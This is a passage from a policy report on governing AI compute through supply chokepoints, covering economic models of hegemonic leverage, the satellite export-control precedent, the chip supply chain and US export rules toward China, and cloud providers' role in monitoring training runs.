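For goods, if a hegemon controls 95 percent of the supply, a cutoff raises the price by 82 percent. The rise is 46 percent at 85 percent control and 15 percent at 50 percent control. Losing the first ten points of control therefore weakens the hegemon's threat more than losing the next 35, so the first alternative source reduces its leverage the most.

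Most of that leverage disappears rather than passing to the new supplier. A new supplier with 10 percent of a goods market could raise the price by only about 2 percent if it withdrew. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a small or medium-sized economy with one such alternative can resist much of a hegemon's pressure without becoming dependent on the alternative. They see the same logic in the "China + 1" rule, under which Western managers keep at least one supplier outside China.

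ω measures everything that would disappear in the same cutoff, whichever companies or countries it comes from. The American share of most countries' imported financial services is already high, but the coalition of the United States and its allies often controls more than 80 or 90 percent, and its power is much larger as a result. A second supplier in an allied country that joined every cutoff would leave ω where it was. The price model and the four cases agree on this: leverage falls when a supplier appears that would not go along.

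The hegemon's power over a country depends on the price factor, the share of the country's budget spent on the input, and whether the country can make the input at home. Clayton and colleagues assume that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases but not to build a new industry, so their figures are a poor guide to the first weeks of a cutoff.

Applied loosely to AI, the result suggests that the governments that now control exports of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would lose far more leverage to a second maker outside their reach than to another independent cloud company. The cloud market already has many sellers, so much of the leverage there may be gone.

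### Keeping power by limiting its use

Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon can gain by restricting itself. In their model, countries can subsidize a home-grown alternative or restrict the use of the hegemon's service before the hegemon makes its demands.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a country's banks would earn 100 with the hegemon's payment system and 60 with a domestic one. The hegemon can demand up to 40, which leaves the banks with the 60 they could have earned at home. The country ends up worse off, because a payment system works better the more banks use it, so banks that move to the foreign one weaken the domestic one they would have to fall back on. In the simplest version of the model, every country therefore bans the hegemon's service, and the hegemon ends up with no power.

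But if the hegemon commits in advance to take only 10, the banks keep 90. The country then lets them use the service, and the hegemon collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that a small enough promised share always leaves the hegemon better off than making no promise, and the other countries gain too. They interpret international organizations as rules that a powerful country accepts because the rules persuade other countries to stay.

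The equivalent for AI would be an authority that used its control over chips or cloud computing only for published safety reasons. Foreign buyers would then have less reason to pay for a substitute. This extends the model, and it works only if buyers believe the authority will keep to those reasons. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful governments may have become less committed to such rules in recent years.

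CNAS (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about chips. It argues that the United States was giving up long-term leverage over Chinese AI by denying China advanced chips, and would do better to keep China dependent and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve. But the commentary recommends restraint without a binding promise, and a buyer who knows that the seller is keeping the threat for later still has a reason to find another seller.

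### When one supplier is not enough

The argument so far assumes that a customer can switch from one supplier to another. That is often true for a small job, such as running an open-weight model, but it may not be for a frontier training run, because few companies have tens of thousands of suitable chips free at once. If a hundred firms rent out AI chips but only five could take the job, the regulator needs only those five to refuse.

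Further up the chain, a nominal substitute can be even less useful. Marciniak argues that the power of a chokepoint depends not only on market share but also on the cost of switching, the stocks buyers hold, the time a factory needs to test and approve a new supplier, and the time it takes to build new capacity. Moving to a different chip can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers.

These obstacles hurt the customer but help the regulator, because a refusal keeps working for as long as the customer cannot switch. Anything that makes a second supplier a better backup, such as software that runs on several kinds of chip, also makes it a better way around a refusal. If a developer can combine several small suppliers, the number that could take the job grows quickly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryć, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes training methods that need less communication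 between chips, which lets a developer spread a run across several clusters.

### Leverage over trade and oversight of safety

Much of the evidence about chokepoints comes from export controls and sanctions, which are often meant to win a trade dispute or hold back a rival. A critic can fairly say that losing this kind of leverage does not reduce safety. An article in Lawfare lists limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and geopolitical competition among the goals that governments pursue through compute. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments have so far used compute governance to limit or block American adversaries' access to advanced AI.

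Proponents reply that cutting off supply works the same way whatever the purpose. Stopping an unsafe training run and slowing a rival's industry both require suppliers to refuse a customer, and a supplier that ignores one request can ignore the other. A second source that frees a country from trade pressure will also be available to a reckless developer there.

But the objection does narrow the argument. A government can regulate companies on its own territory by law, whether or not the supplier is a monopoly. Concentration matters most where a government has no legal authority over the users and must rely on a supplier within its reach. Redundancy is therefore likely to weaken governability more across borders than inside them. Whether losing an export control makes people less safe depends on what the control was stopping.

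### Abuse of control

An authority that can cut off a dangerous developer can also cut off a critic, a competitor of a favored company or a country whose votes it dislikes. Sastry and colleagues, who make the main case for governing compute, list concentration of power and threats to privacy among its risks.

In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon has an interest in making substitutes worse, so it pushes foreign firms away from their domestic suppliers to make those firms more dependent on it. An overseer whose authority came from a monopoly would have a similar reason to oppose new suppliers, and could call them a safety risk whether or not they were.

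The arithmetic in the worked example weakens oversight, but it also protects people when an order is improper. If three companies each independently obey a bad order with probability 70 percent, all three will obey it only 34.3 percent of the time. A rule that makes suppliers obey together removes this protection against misuse as well as the obstacle to legitimate oversight.

Some writers would rather not rely on such control at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and warns that drastic interventions to control a superintelligent AI would make things much worse. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand harm from AI, not a supply chain's ability to keep running. A follow-up from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that attempts to stop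 AI capabilities from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. It also concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

One reply is that refusing to govern a chokepoint does not remove it. If a single company makes a machine that everyone needs, it and its home government can already choose whom to serve. The remaining choice is whether published rules and courts constrain that power. Another reply is that suppliers can be made to agree without giving one official the final decision, for example by requiring several independent keyholders to approve a cutoff. Neither reply fully answers the objection. A rule that binds every supplier is only as good as the limits on whoever writes it. Those limits have to exist before the first dispute, because a customer with no other supplier has little bargaining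 power.

### The satellite precedent

Using a lever also gives people a reason to build alternatives beyond its reach. Critics most often cite the precedent of American controls on satellite exports, but its lesson is disputed.

In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's looser rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Soon afterwards a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. American companies helped investigate, and members of Congress concluded that this help might have improved China's missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law that put satellites back under ITAR.

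The US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. These figures come from a 2007 government study and appear again in the *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. The 2007 study put lost foreign sales at an average of $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006. European companies had begun to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts and so needed no American permission. The French company Alcatel, which sold them, raised its market share from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

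Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, gives several reasons to doubt that the controls caused the fall. The American share was back to about its old level by 2009 and reached a record 69 percent in 2013, while the controls still applied. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the sale, so the high share of the late 1990s came largely from sales made under an earlier period of ITAR control. The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, near the end of the years in which the American share was low. Hoffner attributes much of the drop to the collapse of the telecommunications boom. The most profitable ITAR-free model also turned out to contain American parts for which some suppliers had neglected to get licenses.

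Hoffner's dates are strong evidence against the simple story that controls created rivals who then took the market. The controls may still have done harm, since the American share might have been higher without them. In the 2014 survey, 223 respondents said that the controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products. Those respondents had an interest in looser rules, but *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that foreign companies still use "ITAR-free" as a selling point to compete for market share.

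In *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis treats satellites as one of several cases in which American export restrictions helped foreign competitors. When the United States refused to sell Turkey drones, Turkey built its own and became a major competitor. American controls on encryption software, in force until 1999, let foreign companies start to displace American ones. Lewis expects chip controls to end up strengthening China's AI and chip industry. In his account, though, American companies overtook their foreign rivals once the encryption controls ended and came to dominate internet software. So a rival that controls help to create need not be permanent.

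*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a more measured conclusion from the same satellite history. It finds that the controls hindered rivals without stopping them, and that they worked less well as the technology became common. It attributes their temporary success to the geographic concentration of the supply chain, and concludes that controls are likely to be weak where many interchangeable suppliers are spread across several countries. This supports the claim that extra suppliers make refusal less effective, with evidence from a real industry rather than invented probabilities.

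AI chips are probably harder to replace than satellites were, because they depend on some of the most difficult manufacturing ever attempted. This difficulty affects how long it will take to develop a substitute more than whether anyone will try, and China is already trying to develop one.

The order of events matters here. In the four-step argument, redundancy reduces governability, but in this case an authority's use of its control leads to redundancy. This is the worst kind for the overseer, because the new suppliers exist specifically to avoid obeying it. An authority that loses leverage this way does so because of how it used its power, not because customers wanted a backup for power cuts.

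Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that the United States and its partners stop treating chips as a permanent chokepoint and govern through several layers, combining export controls with compute thresholds and controls on access to running models. This gives the overseer redundancy. If checks at the chip, cloud and model layers each independently stopped half of all attempts to evade controls, only one attempt in eight would get past all three. The calculation fails if one trick, such as a false company name, defeats every check.

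### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would reject the argument's premise. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller 2024) holds that "AI" is a loose label for applications of ordinary computing, which are too many and too varied to govern as a separate thing. They depend on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. To govern AI, a state would have to govern semiconductors, cloud companies, the internet, data and software together, and no state has authority over all of that. Mueller concludes that many current proposals are infeasible, or would centralize power to an extraordinary degree that could backfire on their proponents. If he is right, extra suppliers reduce governability very little, because there was little to begin with.

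The main reply comes from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that an authority that wants to know who is training the largest models can track a small class of chips and ignore the world's other computers. Akimitsu's concentration scores suggest that each side is right about part of the supply chain. The low scores for cloud services and model usage fit Mueller's picture of a scattered system with many decision makers, but the scores for advanced packaging and lithography do not.

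However, governing the concentrated end of the supply chain does not help with every problem, because most of the harms Mueller has in mind come from particular applications. A lithography monopoly does not help a regulator concerned about a chatbot's medical advice, so a second manufacturer would not make that regulator's job harder.

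## Chips: many designers, few factories

Buyers of AI chips can choose among several designers, but most of those designers depend on the same chip manufacturer, the same three memory makers and the same maker of lithography machines. China is the exception. American export controls keep its companies from buying the best foreign chips and machines, so they are building their own supply chain.

### Who designs the chips

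Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to other companies. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers (Google's are called TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and outside developers usually rent them. Huawei leads in China, where Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also expanding production.

Most designers do not disclose how many chips they sell, so any market share is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue, and warns that its figures often carry significant uncertainty. To compare different chips, it counts each one as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. On that scale, it expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000, less than 4 percent as many. It expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip does roughly a seventh as much arithmetic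 on paper.

Memory purchases give a rough idea of how much of the market the other designers hold. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 44 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Google, Amazon, AMD and others share the rest, so by this measure they already have nearly half the market. The measure is imperfect because designers pair different amounts of memory with the same amount of computing, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs.

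By contrast, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the research papers that name each chip, finds that Nvidia still dominates. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year, while mentions of TPUs fell by 7 percent. Apple's chips were mentioned more than AMD's, though hardly anyone uses them for frontier training. The count probably reflects what researchers have on their desks more than what the large developers buy.

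### The suppliers behind each designer

The table traces each designer's AI chips back through the chain.

| Designer | Factory | High-bandwidth memory | Lithography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines |
| AMD | TSMC | The same three makers | The same machines |
| Google | TSMC | The same three makers | The same machines |
| Amazon | TSMC | The same three makers | The same machines |
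| Huawei | SMIC, after earlier use of TSMC | CXMT and XMC, plus foreign stock and smuggled memory | Older deep ultraviolet machines |

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC, so even a developer that bought from all four would lose every source of new chips if TSMC stopped production. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, and a designer could move some orders to them, but only after adapting the design to a different manufacturing process.

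Some designers also rely on the same outside firms for engineering. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, an online guide to the industry, says that Google and Meta design their chips with Broadcom, while Amazon and Microsoft work with Marvell. It puts Broadcom's share of the custom AI chip market at about 70 percent and Marvell's at about 25 percent. A problem at Broadcom could therefore delay several companies' chips.

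Adding chip designers does not increase the supply of chips while factories and memory makers are at full capacity. A chip that Google orders from TSMC uses capacity that Nvidia could have bought. Even Nvidia, which has the largest allocation of high-bandwidth memory, plans to lower the memory specifications of its flagship chip next year because memory is scarce and expensive, according to Epoch AI. Having more designers gives buyers bargaining power and a choice of products, but the shortage affects every designer at once.

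### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

An ordinary export rule applies to goods that leave the country that wrote the rule. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may never enter the United States, so the United States relies on a broader test, the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made chip can need American permission if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Leading factories all use American equipment, and most designers use American software, so nearly every advanced AI chip meets the test.

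The current controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The bureau (BIS) can also restrict particular companies. When it listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, every foreign factory making chips for them needed an American license to deliver them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A new BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 keeps the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in force worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

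American export controls are close to a common rule for chip factories because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use American technology. A Chinese designer that TSMC turns away meets the same obstacle at the other two. A second leading chip manufacturer in South Korea or the United States would protect buyers against an earthquake in Taiwan without weakening American control. That control would weaken if someone built a factory without American technology, and the export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to try.

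The rule also depends on the factory knowing whom it is really supplying, since it could otherwise supply a listed company in good faith. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, contained processors made by TSMC, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. BIS now requires factories and packaging companies to assume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do so in three ways, which rely on approved designers, approved packaging companies, or designers who meet set criteria for authorization (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The November rule narrowed these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters.

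### What may go to China

BIS sorts chips partly by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more memory. It performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The newer B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and scores 54,000.

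The rules for exports to China set one limit at 21,000 and a second on memory speed. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below both limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Sale | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| H200-class or weaker restricted chip, from the United States to a user in China | License needed; BIS decides case by case |
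| Stronger chip, such as Blackwell, to China | License needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Restricted chip to a Chinese-owned company in another country | License needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Restricted chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License needed since November 19, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers |
| Restricted chip for a data center anywhere that supplies significant computing to Chinese-owned companies | License needed since November 19 |

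The third row concerns a dispute over subsidiaries, which BIS settled in guidance of May 31. The guidance confirmed that the license requirement applies to a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The last row covers renting chips abroad.

An exporter who wants a license to ship H200-class chips to China must certify that the sales will not delay deliveries to American buyers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. The Chinese recipient must screen its own remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch. BIS still refuses by default to license shipments to China from any country other than the United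 States, so a chip from Taiwan has to pass through the United States first. The condition about factory capacity shows that American officials think buyers in both countries compete for TSMC's production.

Congress is about to make some of this harder to change. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require tracking chips after export. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. The bills still needed approval from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking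 Committee, who gave it on December 3.

US licensing of chip exports to China went from a presumption of refusal in 2025 to case-by-case review in January 2026, and a statutory ban on stronger chips may follow within a year. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal. It has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its last reported quarter. A Chinese developer planning a data center for 2028 can't know which of these policies will apply then. That uncertainty is a reason to buy from Huawei even when Nvidia's chip is better and currently legal.

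### How a supplier cutoff changed Huawei's chips

In December 2024 the United States imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory for China. Chinese firms had expected the controls and stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. The stockpile delayed the controls' effect on Huawei by about two years, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. That will be the first real test of whether Chinese suppliers can replace the foreign ones.

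Huawei has already changed its products to conserve its scarce high-bandwidth memory. To answer a request, a model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of reading from memory. Huawei has split its new Ascend 950 into two versions, one for each stage. The 950PR handles the first stage with slower memory, which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can already produce in volume. The 950DT handles the second and uses high-bandwidth memory.

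Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much it still depends on foreign memory.

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
| --- | --- |
| 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese makers can supply |
| 430,000 | Foreign memory from the stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled foreign memory |

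Only a sixth of the chips contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had no other memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also received ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese firms will supply to it in 2028, worth more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's that year. Smugglers also bring computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3.

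Chinese memory production is growing very fast. CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, expects it to use 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei will still not match Nvidia's output of computing power, because Nvidia's chips will by then do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

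### Chinese lithography

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's newest processors without extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines, whose light is too coarse to print the finest lines in one pass. Factories therefore expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each added exposure takes time and can introduce a defect, so output falls and cost rises.

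SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, since China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to be ready before then. Huawei plans to get around the limit by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built that way will not arrive until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

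SMIC's supply chain is less separate from the American-controlled one than it looks, because its older machines also come from abroad. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. These machines need spare parts and visits from engineers, so the supplier has leverage over factories that already exist. Under the MATCH Act, ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Withholding service could slowly reduce SMIC's current output, whereas a ban on new sales only limits its growth.

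### Whether the controls slow China or speed its substitution

The controls have reduced China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this was about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Although the Horinger site is a showpiece of Chinese self-reliance, it uses Ascend 910C and 910B chips, so it probably contains processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

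Even a small share of American capacity is a lot of computing. If the chips at Horinger worked together as well as H100s do, they could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about five days. The controls limit how many large models Chinese developers can train and how many users they can serve, but don't prevent them from training a model of that size.

Software is another obstacle, though probably a temporary one. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run on the chips and went back to Nvidia.

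Running models on Chinese chips has gone better. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. This is a real change, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had earlier found that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware. Training may follow. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

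Export controls contribute to this progress by sending Chinese developers to Huawei. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI companies push its chips to their limits and report the faults they find, and Huawei now gets the same kind of feedback. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, although it says the process is still at an early stage.

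Selling China more chips might not stop it from developing its own, because Beijing may want domestic chips whatever Washington allows. SemiAnalysis compares the situation with the 2010s, when China shut Google out to foster its own internet companies, with no American export ban to provoke it. Supporters of the controls also point out how much computing power China would gain from more sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By Epoch AI's measure, that is more than three times Huawei's entire 2026 output.

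On this evidence, the controls have slowed China far more than they have helped it. Even under generous assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts would no longer hold if China built an extreme ultraviolet machine early. It is also impossible to know how hard China would have tried to develop its own chips without the controls. James Lewis expects the controls to strengthen China's chip industry eventually, and he could still prove right in the 2030s.

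American regulators cannot use licenses to withhold the computing power of Ascend chips made entirely from Chinese parts. Control over these chips passes to Chinese regulators, because Huawei, SMIC and CXMT all answer to Beijing. Outsiders can still observe the sites that house computing power. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images of its buildings, and weaker chips make such sites easier to find because they need more power and space for the same work.

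### Gallium and rare earths

China holds the same kind of power over minerals, and in 2025 it used that power more widely than in its gallium ban. In April it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Rare earth magnets drive the precise motors in many machines, including those that make chips. In October it announced a rule, similar to the foreign direct product rule, that would have required a Chinese license for some goods made abroad if they contained more than a trace of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. In November, after talks with the US government, China suspended the October rule for a year and its ban on selling gallium to the United States until late November 2026.

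In return, the United States suspended its recent extension of trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed Chinese firms. The suspension lasts a year, until November 9, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume chip sales to China earlier in 2025 to restart shipments of important materials.

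So a control that its supporters defend on security grounds became something to trade for minerals. An authority can hold a chokepoint and still be unable to use it if the other side holds one too. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government complained in turn when American lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026.

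Dependence on China is probably easier to escape than dependence on ASML, because Western plants could start recovering gallium again, while a rival to ASML would take many years to build and might fail. But a mineral cutoff would hurt sooner than a cutoff of ASML's machines, because chipmakers can keep using the machines they already have.

### Nvidia's change of leadership

On November 12, 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Nvidia's shares opened 12 to 14 percent lower, and the company's value dropped below $4 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The bank Bernstein halved its price target. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession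 fears* (Almazora, 2026) linked the fall to worries about who would succeed Huang and how much of the AI market depends on one company. The shares recovered most of the loss that day and closed down 4.3 percent, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026). The board reinstated Huang on November 23.

The share price measures expected profits, and a resignation does not stop TSMC's production lines, so the episode was a mild test of the chip supply. It was a much harder test of chip policy, since a scandal at one company quickly affected the rules for everyone who buys from it. AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that on the day of the resignation House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. The new BIS rule followed within a week.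 Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which attributed the timing to Huang's troubles.

These measures were already under way when the scandal sped them up. People in the industry had long been waiting for the BIS rule, and lawmakers had been trying to add the three bills to the defense bill since July. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, were already investigating Nvidia's Chinese sales and the government's licensing of them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

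Nvidia also changed its own conduct. When it announced Huang's return, Nvidia disclosed that its board had consulted senior American officials before deciding, and that it had set up a committee on national security and export controls. On November 30 it promised to make neoclouds use a tool that verifies who is using its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Because so many neoclouds depend on Nvidia, its sales terms can impose a check on much of the industry faster than most legislatures could. A neocloud that buys from AMD instead avoids Nvidia's terms but is still subject to the November rule, which covers restricted chips from every designer.

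## Cloud computing: several providers and the new chip-rental companies

Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, so an authority could most easily find out who is training a large model, and have the training stopped, through those companies. Developers can add a cloud provider more easily than a supplier at any earlier stage of the supply chain, because it takes a contract and some engineering work. The largest developers have each added several providers since 2024.

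### What a cloud company can see and stop

A cloud company knows who signed the contract and how they pay. It knows how many chips of each kind a customer uses and for how long, because it bills by the hour, and it can measure how much data moves between the machines and out to the internet. It usually doesn't know what the data contains. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how providers encrypt customers' data and promise confidentiality in their policies.

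A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used from the bill, without opening any of the customer's files. Suppose the bill is for 9.4 million hours on H100 chips. At the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, that is at most 3.4 × 10^25 operations. At the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, it is about 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

A cloud provider can often tell what kind of job it is hosting. Training keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, constantly exchanging results. A service that answers users is busier at some times of day than others and sends out many small replies. But a training run on protein data and one on novels may look the same from outside.

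A provider can also close an account at any stage of a job. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, compare this with selling chips. A government can control where a chip first goes but has no direct control over who gets it next. A cloud company keeps the chip and can withdraw access from a customer or a whole country.

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show that a cloud provider can cut off a customer's services, but that this power is limited when the customer can move to another provider. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after The Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's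 content. The Guardian's sources said the unit had already moved the data out and planned to store it with Amazon. If they were right, Microsoft's refusal did little more than end its own involvement.

### The case for using clouds as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments should give compute providers legal duties, much as they require banks to check customers for money laundering. It describes four roles for providers. As securers, they protect models and data centers from theft and attack. As record keepers, they store information a regulator may later need. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether a customer's description of its work fits the chip-hours it bought. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules.

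A regulator can use a cloud provider's bill to check what a developer reports about a training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can do much of this checking with non-confidential information that they mostly already have. That information can show whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used.

Providers have commercial reasons to be lenient with developers, though, and the sums involved have grown since 2024. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large one in OpenAI. A provider that cuts off a developer may therefore lose its biggest customer and part of its own investment, so the regulator would have to inspect the providers too.

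Privacy also limits compute monitoring. Lu argues that monitoring raises serious constitutional problems in the United States if it requires access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build a way to decrypt it. Counting chip-hours mostly avoids these problems, but a regulator who wanted to know whether a customer was designing a pathogen would face them.

Total training compute may also become less useful to track. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can do better with more compute while answering. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A provider that watches only for big training runs would miss a customer who gets dangerous results by running a modest model for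 a very long time. Goemans and colleagues list governance at the cloud level among the ways to cover this gap.

### The customer-identification rule

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an executive order of January 2021, and the reports on AI training on the order of October 2023.

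Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 order on his first day. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly for the risks they described.

In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary scheme can help a company that already wants to report but worries about breaking its promises to customers, though it does nothing about companies that would rather not know about misuse.

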